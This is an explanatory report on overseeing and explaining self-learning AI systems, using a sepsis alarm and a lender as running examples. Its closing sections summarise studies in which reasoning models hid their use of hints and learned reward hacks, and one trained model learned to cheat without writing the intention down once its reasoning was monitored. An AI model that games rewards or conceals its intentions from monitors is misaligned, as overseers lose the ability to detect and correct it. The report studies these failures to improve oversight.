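| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the hospital could fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | A nurse sees an alert but not the readings behind it |
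| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | The safety officer cannot suspend learning without the supplier's permission |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | A nurse at the end of a night shift dismisses an alert without reading it |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A manager who promised savings from the alarm reviews its missed cases |

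An overseer has causal power only if the controls work. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". Each of the four conditions can be met more or less fully, and how much is enough depends on the job.

A weekly update mainly weakens epistemic access. Nurses learn where an alarm is weak by seeing it fail, which doesn't happen often. If the alarm misses 4 cases in a week when nurses work 420 shifts, that is one missed case per 105 shifts. A nurse who works four shifts a week would be on duty for a missed case about once every six months, and the alarm would update 26 times in that period.

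Nurses can pool what they learn, but an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose the alarm catches 16 of 20 sepsis cases, and all four that it misses are patients whose heart medicine keeps their pulse low. The nurses have worked this out, so they check such patients by hand and find three of the four, leaving one case unnoticed. After an update, the alarm catches all the heart patients but misses three people who have recently had surgery. It now catches 17 of 20 cases, but three go unnoticed because the nurses are still checking the heart patients.

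*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment with the same rise in accuracy. People worked with a classifier for 150 rounds, and after 75 rounds the experimenters replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. If the new version failed on a different kind of case, the team did worse than it would have with the old one. If the new version only removed some of the old errors, for example by failing on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, the team improved. The disruption passed once people had learned the new pattern of errors, but nurses whose alarm changes every Sunday might never have enough time to learn it.

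*Update Opacity* (2026) describes how this could happen in stroke care. After new scanner software changes the images, a supplier retrains a triage program and adjusts its threshold. The program gets better overall and stays within its approved limits, but clinicians learned when to rely on it under the old settings.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

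Automation bias is harder to measure outside the laboratory. An external audit found that Spanish police officers followed Viogén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could reflect blind trust or a good program. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and an overseer reverses 50. If those are the 50 wrong ones, all 1,000 final decisions are right. If the overseer picks 50 at random, only two or three of them will be wrong, and the number of right decisions falls to about 905. The overseer agrees with the system 95% of the time in both cases, so auditors have to count reversals of right and wrong outputs separately.

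They also need to know which outputs were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why this is hard to judge when the issue is fairness in hiring. The supplier may define fairness with a statistical measure, while EU courts have relied more on context, so it may be unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

People can also trust a system too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant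 had done.

One group chose without help. Another had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The experimenters told participants which AI they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

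Participants followed the two AIs equally, but neither very closely. They chose an applicant whose overall grade was two points higher only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Without an AI, participants had favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, and participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

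These professionals knew that the generic AI discriminated and were free to ignore it, so they had knowledge and power. The condition they met least well was probably fitting intentions. In interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The experiment also paid participants for picking strong performers and did not reward fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict when the same manager has to hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness.

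### Quiet systems and noisy ones

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, and that Uber's system had done too little to ensure she kept watch. Operators in such jobs rarely see a failure, so they gradually stop looking for one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls this loss of vigilance well documented.

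Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system nearly always works. If nothing bad happens for a while, people may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". An update that makes the alarm more reliable could therefore make its overseers less attentive. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony in 1983: engineers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

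Alarm fatigue is nearly the reverse problem. Staff hear so many false alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding. Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's model had an hourly ratio of 24 false alerts for every true one. At that ratio, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend two hours on false alarms for every true one. These figures measure the burden on staff, but a hospital would still have to count how many true alerts its nurses ignore.

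Reducing one of these two problems makes the other worse. Raising the alarm's threshold gives nurses fewer false alarms, but the alarm also misses more sepsis cases, leaving them to people who have grown used to it being silent.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

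The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
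| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for oversight, since organisations often buy an AI because it does better than their staff.

However, oversight doesn't always require a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding, and the "synergy" that Vaccaro and colleagues tested for is the most demanding. A ward that can switch safely to hand scoring has achieved the first level, even if its nurses predict sepsis less accurately than the alarm.

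Experiments that score only accuracy can also undervalue overseers who prevent the worst errors. If nurses who don't trust the alarm when it stays silent find one more case of sepsis a week but raise 30 more false alarms, they lower accuracy. They also lower the risk, because the hospital scores a missed case as 100 and a false alarm as 1.

### When explanations help and when they only raise trust

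Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, even though they should help an overseer spot mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether the decisions were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

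| | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how reliable the AI is. The evidence is correlational, since none of the studies varied only the feedback. The interval in the second row also includes zero.

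An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When the AI recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Yet the EDPS also cites a 2023 study suggesting that explanations can reduce undue trust, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and something is at stake. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it makes the answer easier to check. A nurse told that "the lactate level has doubled since noon" can check the laboratory results, but she has nothing to look up if told only that "the patient's overall profile suggests sepsis".

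Trust scores don't show how often clinicians would notice an AI tool's errors. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics rated their trust in an explainable tool at 5.18 out of 7. Their trust grew when the factors behind a prediction matched what they knew about the disease. Checking for that match is sensible, but a prediction can be wrong for the patient even when the factors behind it are plausible.

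Explanations may work better when they describe the fault the overseer is meant to find. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this on non-experts making simulated parole decisions. They saw the AI's recommendation and, in one condition, an explanation indicating low or high bias. The explanations made their decisions fairer. By contrast, when Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals that an AI penalised women, they still followed its advice. Parole and hiring differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that the professionals had to consider money and an imagined employer's interests.

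The hospital's explanations appear only with alerts, so they can help a nurse recognise a false alarm but not a missed case, which produces no alert. The hospital could display the estimate and its main causes for every patient, but nurses would then have far more to read.

Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. By the time a diagnosis is settled, the nurse may have forgotten the alert. The feedback loop can also mislead nurses who learn from the records into distrusting the alerts that did the most good.

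### Fewer cases, planted errors and second readers

Sending people only the cases where they are likely to be useful can save their attention. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system goes ahead if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate. The probability is calculated from earlier cases with known answers, so the hospital would have to recalculate it after each update. Tuttle and colleagues' simulation showed that simply muting alerts is a poor substitute.

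To keep screeners alert, airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for people who oversee automated decisions. Fake sepsis alerts would waste nurses' time and might teach them to ignore real ones, so the hospital would do better to plant errors in the records that doctors review.

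Planted errors can also be used to measure how well overseers spot errors. Suppose doctors spot 24 of 30 planted cases over three months, or 80%. If they find 12 real missed cases in the same records, the true number is probably about 15 (12/0.8). With only 30 planted cases, the detection rate could be from 61% to 92%, so the true number could be between 13 and 20. This estimate is valid only if planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. That may no longer be true after an update, because the new version may make errors unlike those planted last year.

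A second doctor's review helps most when the two doctors work separately. If each spots 70% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they spot 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). The gain is smaller if the second doctor sees the first one's verdict, or if both have seen the alarm's estimate. Sterz and colleagues suggest having people form their own view before they see the system's output. This suits a review of records but not a bedside alarm, which is meant to interrupt.

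The case for rotation is mostly theoretical. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to give auditors and review panels fixed terms, so that they don't grow too close to the organisations they check. This might protect their independence, but it isn't evidence that rotation keeps people attentive. Rotation also has a drawback in a hospital whose alarm keeps changing, because each new reviewer has to learn the current version's weak points from scratch.

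Training has more support. According to the EDPS, research has shown that people who see a system fail during training can become less prone to automation bias. For a self-learning alarm, the examples of failures should come from recent versions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, adds that satisfying and motivating work makes overseers more likely to have the right intentions for the role.

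### Telling staff what an update changed

People do not reliably notice on their own when a system has become worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites research which found that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. Restored trust is useful only if the system's performance justifies it.

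*Update Opacity* proposes a short banner on the clinician's screen whenever the difference between versions passes a set threshold, with a fuller log for the people responsible for governance. The threshold matters for the sepsis alarm because nurses would soon ignore a banner that appeared every Monday. A nurse who reads "Model updated on 6 December" knows to be careful but not which patients to check, so a more useful banner would be "More likely than before to miss sepsis after surgery". The hospital may not know about such a change, however, because with 20 sepsis cases a week it would have to run both versions on a large store of old cases to find out.

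The hospital could also reject updates that fix some errors but introduce others. In the earlier example, the new version missed 3 of the 16 patients whom the old one had caught, so 19% of the old successes became failures even though accuracy rose. An update that still missed three of the heart patients but nobody else would have the same accuracy and no new failures. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes a retraining method that lets developers give up some accuracy to get fewer new failures. Simulations in three high-stakes fields showed how much accuracy they would lose with different choices. For a system that updates every week, limiting new failures seems more promising than sending notices, because nurses' existing knowledge stays useful and they have nothing extra to read.

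### Does human oversight excuse flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued in 2022 that they do harm. He cites evidence that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. If so, the policies create a false sense of security, and agencies can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person will check it. When the system causes harm, the vendor and the agency can avoid responsibility, and the blame falls on someone who could not have prevented it. Green wants institutions to justify using such a system at all, and to show that people can oversee it before relying on their oversight.

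Several of the EDPS's cases fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded volume, and many sent the notices without a proper review. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers are now making human review their default safeguard for government AI, on the untested assumption that it keeps accountability intact.

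Some researchers dispute the evidence that people can't oversee AI. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed and cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. Berger and colleagues think that experiments have made people look worse at oversight than they are by giving them no chance to learn. These points weaken the claim but don't show that the overseers in a particular office can do the job.

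Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if that person has the knowledge, power and self-control to do it, which supports Green's concern about blame. A nurse who could not have known that Sunday's update had made the alarm worse for surgical patients would not be responsible for trusting it. The EDPS similarly wants investigators to ask why a system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, instead of why the operator missed one. An employer may still blame the nurse unless its procedures prevent that.

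Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together* defends it as a means to fairness, which the paper defines to include accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. A family whose relative died after a missed case may want someone to listen to them and answer for what happened, even if that person doesn't make the alarm more accurate. Gaudeul and colleagues' results count against relying on oversight to prevent discrimination, but they don't bear on accountability or empathy.

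Green's opponents and supporters agree on much of the remedy. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends setting clear guidance on when to override an AI, giving decision-makers data on their own performance, and continuously monitoring outcomes. These measures are compatible with Green's demand that institutions first show that their overseers can do the job.

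That demand is reasonable, but it is expensive to meet when the system keeps learning. A trial in January might show that nurses catch most of the alarm's mistakes, but by March the alarm may be making different ones. The hospital would have to repeat the trial, perhaps with planted cases, after every update that noticeably changes which patients the alarm misses. If it can't afford to repeat the trial that often, it has another reason to update less often.

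## How can a decision be explained when the model keeps changing?

People can ask why a system made a decision, why the decision differs from last month's on the same facts, and what would change it. Staff can answer all three questions from one version of a locked model, but with a self-learning system each question concerns a different version. If a family asks why the sepsis alarm stayed silent one night in January, staff have to examine the version that ran that night. If a nurse asks why identical readings now give a lower estimate, they have to compare two versions. A person who wants a different decision next time needs to know about a version that may not exist yet.

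*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly distinguishes contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from "recourse", which aims to change a future one.

### The record of a decision

None of these questions has a reliable answer unless the organisation saved the right things at the time. For the alarm, and for an agent that works with stored notes, the list is short:

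| What to save | Example | What staff can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The readings as they arrived, including gaps | Whether a late laboratory result caused the silence |
| Output | An estimate of 22% and no alert | How close the patient came to the threshold |
| Version | One number covering weights, memory, tools and workflow | Which system made the decision |
| Retrieved material | The full text of every note the agent read | Whether an outdated or poisoned note misled it |
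| Active rules | The 25% threshold, the shield's limit, any muting | Whether the model or a rule kept the alarm silent |
| Random choices | The seed, or the choices themselves | Whether the same input could have led to another result |
| Human action | A nurse dismissed the alert at 02:14 and gave a reason | Whether a person changed the outcome |

Storage is rarely the obstacle for a small model. If patients stay five days on average, the alarm makes about 120,000 estimates a week. Each estimate uses 50 readings, which makes 6 million numbers a week, or roughly 50 megabytes. But saving every version of a 500-gigabyte language model that changed every five hours would take about 875 terabytes a year, so its operator would probably save only the differences between versions.

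A log can look complete and still be of little use. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes tests in which software extracted each decision from an agent's output. When the software found no permitted decision in a compliance task, it entered "investigate" by default, and the log did not show whether the agent had actually chosen that option. In some cases the software also rewrote the log and left the lists of tool results empty.

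According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), an auditor needs more than the model's response to reconstruct why an organisation adopted a result. Hospital staff should therefore be able to use the version number to look up that version's test results, who approved it and the records it learned from. If they suspect that bad records kept the alarm from sounding in January, they can retrain that version without those records and see whether the alarm would have sounded.

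### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, staff feed the saved input to the saved version of the model and check that it gives the same output. This is easy for the sepsis alarm, because the same weights and readings give the same estimate.

Explaining a past decision is harder when the agent has a memory. Suppose a customer-service agent refuses a refund in January because a stored note says the customer has already had one. In February the agent merges that note with another, and the mention of the earlier refund is lost. In March, staff replay the request with January's weights and March's memory, and the agent grants the refund. They might conclude that the refusal was a random error, when it was based on the original note. Saving the note's reference number would not have helped, because the text stored under that number changed.

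The other difficulty is that a language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. Setting its "temperature" to 0 makes it always pick the most likely word, which in theory removes the randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of models on shared servers still varies because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how many requests the server processes together. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed gives exactly the same output when replayed.

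*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that at temperature 0, the wording differed in about 1–7% of cases, but more than 99% of answers were equivalent in meaning. That is good enough for a single answer, but if 1% of steps differ in meaning, a task with 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one such difference.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that avoids the problem by recording every response from the model and its tools. During a replay, it uses the recorded responses instead of calling the model again. The replay shows exactly what happened, but not what would have happened without a particular note, because the software has no recorded response to a request without that note. To find out, staff need to run the saved version many times, with and without the note. If it refuses the refund in 48 of 50 runs with the note and in 5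 of 50 without it, the note was very probably the reason.

### Dividing an estimate among the inputs

A replay confirms that the alarm's estimate was 30% without explaining it. Feature attribution divides the estimate among the inputs, most often with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and a fever, and staff calculate what two versions of the alarm would estimate with some of the readings hidden:

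| Readings available | January's version | March's version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 5% |
| Fever only | 6% | 12% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In January's version, low blood pressure adds 8 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes after the fever. Its share is the average, 16 points. Fever adds 4 points or 20, so its share is 12. Together they make 28 points, exactly the gap between 2% and 30%. For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

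φ(i) = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (d × C(d − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here d is the number of inputs, v(S) is the estimate with only the inputs in S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i. With two inputs, each of the two terms in the sum has a weight of one half. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets in all, so software estimates the shares from a random sample of orders of the inputs.

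In March's model, the same calculation gives blood pressure 10.5 points and fever 17.5. The estimate is still 30%, but fever now contributes more than blood pressure. Anyone who explained January's alert with March's model would give the family the wrong main reason, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the estimates match.

Attribution also depends on how the software hides an input. It usually fills the gap with values from other cases, and it can either respect the links between inputs or ignore them. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) show the difference in *iSAGE*, using artificial data in which people with a salary above 75,000 never receive a commission. When the filled-in values respected that link, commission had no significant importance, because salary already provided the same useful information. When they ignored the link, commission became important, which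 showed that the model had learned to use it. Both results are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The hospital should choose one method and keep it, because a change of method could look like a change in the alarm.

### Attributions that keep up with the model

Overseers also want to know what a model relies on in general. The usual methods calculate this from a stored dataset and a fixed model, so they give wrong results when either one changes. The *iSAGE* method updates its answer with each new case:

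1. It puts the inputs in a random order and starts from the model's average prediction.
2. It reveals the inputs one at a time, filling those still hidden with values from recent cases.
3. It records how much each newly revealed input reduces the model's error.
4. It blends that reduction, Δ, into the input's running importance:

new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × Δ

The setting α (alpha) determines how quickly old cases lose influence. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method that swaps in an old value for one input and measures the rise in error. It relates α to a window of N cases by α = 2/(N + 1), so an α of 0.01 corresponds to about the last 199 cases. If an input's true importance suddenly changes, the running figure covers half the distance to the new value in about 70 cases. A larger α makes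 the figure react faster but fluctuate more.

Both methods revealed a change that performance figures alone would not have shown. In a well-known stream of electricity-market data, one price input has no values for roughly the first 20,000 observations. The model started to rely on this input once the values began, but its performance did not visibly change. In a simulated water network, the importance scores made it easy to see which pressure sensor had failed.

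Muschalik and colleagues also built artificial streams for which they knew the correct importance scores. When the streams changed most often, their method had a mean squared error of 0.038. Recalculating the scores over the last 1,000 cases took 20 times as much computation but gave a larger error, 0.420, because some of those cases came from before the latest change.

The results came from benchmarks and simulations, and the researchers say that how people use such explanations still needs rigorous testing. Because the method measures error, a hospital would also have to wait for each patient's diagnosis and then calculate the scores with the saved version of the model used for that patient.

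### Why the same facts now give a different decision

Suppose a lender approves a loan if

2 × income + tenure ≥ 10

with income in tens of thousands of pounds and tenure in full years with the current employer. After an update, the rule is

1.5 × income + 2 × tenure ≥ 11

An applicant who earns £40,000 and has two years of tenure scores 10 under both rules, but only the old rule approves the loan. "You scored 10 and needed 11" is true but leaves out most of what changed. Income now contributes 2 points less, tenure contributes 2 points more, and the pass mark has risen by 1. For an applicant who earns £50,000 and has no tenure, the lower weight on income would be the main reason for the refusal.

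Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, argue that people who already understand a model should get an explanation of only what has changed. One measure of the change is the average gap between the old and new versions' outputs over all cases, but a small average can hide a large change for a few people. If an update moves the estimates of 10 patients in 1,000 by 40 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average gap is only 0.4 points. The hospital should therefore also list the patients whose estimates moved most.

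Staff would tire of an explanation after every update, and some explanations would describe changes that the next update reverses. Muschalik and colleagues' method compares the current model with an earlier reference version and explains a change only when it reaches a size the user has set. For the alarm, the reference should be the version last explained to staff. If the software compared each week's model only with the previous week's, 20 small changes could add up to a different alarm without triggering an explanation.

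*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) uses a more direct method, subtracting one version's attributions from the other's. In the sepsis example, this gives −5.5 points for blood pressure and +5.5 for fever. Across 45 comparisons on small standard datasets, several cosmetic changes left the ten most important inputs identical, while deeper changes to the model shifted the attributions greatly. The method is sensible, but the published text still contains placeholder codes of the kind chatbots leave behind, so its figures need an independent check.

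### Advice that expires

A second applicant earns £30,000 and also has two years of tenure. Under the old rule she scores 8, and the lender refuses her. It gives her a counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000. Six months later, after a promotion, she earns £40,000. But the lender has updated its model. She now scores 1.5 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 10, below the pass mark of 11, so the lender refuses her again. The researchers Ferrario and Loi call such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events", according to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023).

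The advice could also have failed under the old rule. If she had got the rise by changing employers, her tenure would have dropped to zero and the old rule would have given her only 8. Counterfactual explanations often ignore such links between inputs.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often an update invalidates advice. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it rejected, trained a second model of the same type on changed data, and checked whether it would accept people who had followed the advice. The table gives the share of advice that failed when the method looked for the smallest sufficient change:

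| Type of model | Bail data, 1978 to 1980 | Credit data, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 23.7% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% |

None of these four types was safe on both datasets. The larger of two neural networks was safe on both, with failure rates of 0.1% and 0%, but 30% of its advice failed on a third dataset, about school pupils in Jordan and Kuwait. Accuracy was not a useful warning sign, because the logistic regression that invalidated 98.3% of the bail advice was slightly more accurate than the one it replaced. The bail datasets were two years apart, so these failure rates don't carry over to weekly updates, but they do show that a lender can't predict the rate without testing its own model.

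Retraining can invalidate advice even if the world stays the same. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight ways of generating advice against 200 altered versions of each model, some retrained on slightly different data and others with a new random start or a different design. Retraining on a random resample of the data changed only about 5% of predictions on average, yet on a set of home-loan applications, barely half of the advice that asked for the smallest change still worked on the altered models overall. Such advice moves people just past the pass mark, so a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision.

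| Method, on home-loan data | Advice that survived | Average change asked of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| RobX | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, stricter setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The last column shows the size of the change in units of each input's typical spread. RobX moves people towards examples that the model accepts by a comfortable margin, which more than doubles the change they have to make. APΔS requires smaller changes, but it protects only against small adjustments to the model's weights. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its advice still worked after such adjustments, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from a new random start.

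Rawal and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off. Under their assumptions, advice that requires less change from the applicant is more likely to fail. An income of about £46,700 would have satisfied both of the lender's rules, so for its advice to last, the lender would have had to recommend a rise of £16,700 instead of £10,000. Staying two more years in the same job, with no rise, would also have satisfied both. The lender couldn't have known this before the update. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), which describes itself as the first attempt at advice that stays valid when the model changes, has to assume a limit on how much the model will change.

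Advice on how to reverse a decision can fail over time even if the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem in a world with trends such as inflation. They prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail. Recalculating the advice when the person reapplies doesn't solve this, because the new advice also takes time to follow. Their method forecasts the person's circumstances when she is likely to reapply, and it works only as well as the forecast.

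Advice can even stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose model has learned that good software engineers tend to have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company tells rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will use tools that fake activity. Activity then becomes a poor sign of skill, and the retrained model stops giving applicants credit for it. A degree still counts because it gives people skills. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising only on the causes of being qualified, not on symptoms such as GitHub activity.

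### Honouring the old advice

The lender could also honour its original advice. Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that an organisation can do this. For example, the letter could promise the loan to anyone who reaches the stated income within 12 months, even if the model has changed. The lender would need a saved copy of the letter and, if the applicant's other circumstances have changed, of the old rule.

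The lender can bear the loss more easily than the applicant can. Suppose 60 people a year follow the advice and the new model would refuse them all. If 15% of them default at a cost of £5,000 each, the lender loses £45,000. The other 51 repay and bring in £600 each, or £30,600. Keeping the promise therefore costs the lender £14,400 a year, or £240 per person, which it can budget for. An applicant who spent six months earning a promotion for nothing can't spread her loss that way.

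Honouring advice makes less sense if the old rule was discriminatory or easy to cheat, or if places are limited, since guaranteeing one person a job interview may displace a better candidate. It makes no sense for the sepsis alarm, because staff should not treat a patient by a rule they know to be worse. A lender that updates its model every week and won't promise to honour its advice should at least state when the advice expires.

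### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Language models increasingly write the explanations that people receive, even for decisions made by other software. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how 20 models explain refusals made under exact rules. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone made them ineligible. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again.

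Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered a correct reason, mostly in cases with several reasons, 37% gave the person no way to reverse the decision. The leading commercial models did much better, giving workable explanations for 92–99% of refusals with several reasons. Models that reasoned before answering still often failed when there were four or more independent reasons. A second language model missed the problem when Arunkumar asked it whether the reasons were correct, but a strong one caught it when he asked whether acting on them would work. Staff can run the same test on a learned model by changing the inputs that an explanation cites and rerunning the saved version.

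Many language models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not be a "faithful" explanation, meaning one that reflects what actually led to the answer. It is "monitorable" if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate claims, because reasoning can leave out a good deal and still reveal a plan to cheat.

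The best-known test of faithfulness is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

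Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), tested models without hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A, and looked for models that consistently gave contradictory answers and justified each one. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the test with hints. Its results probably differ because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation is hard to do without written steps. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about complicated plans than about small influences on a simple decision.

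Small influences matter for a self-learning agent because each note in its memory can act as a hint. If removing a note changes a decision and the agent's reasoning never mentioned that note, the reasoning did not fully explain the decision. The operator would have to repeat this test for new versions. If the share of affected decisions in which the reasoning mentions the note fell from 39% to 25%, the operator would need about 170 affected decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A program can collect them.

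### Does further training make the reasoning less readable?

Whether a model's written reasoning remains useful for monitoring it depends on what the training rewards. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for reward hacking by another. The monitor detected 95% of certain hacks when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing that intention down. In a later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), ordinary reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

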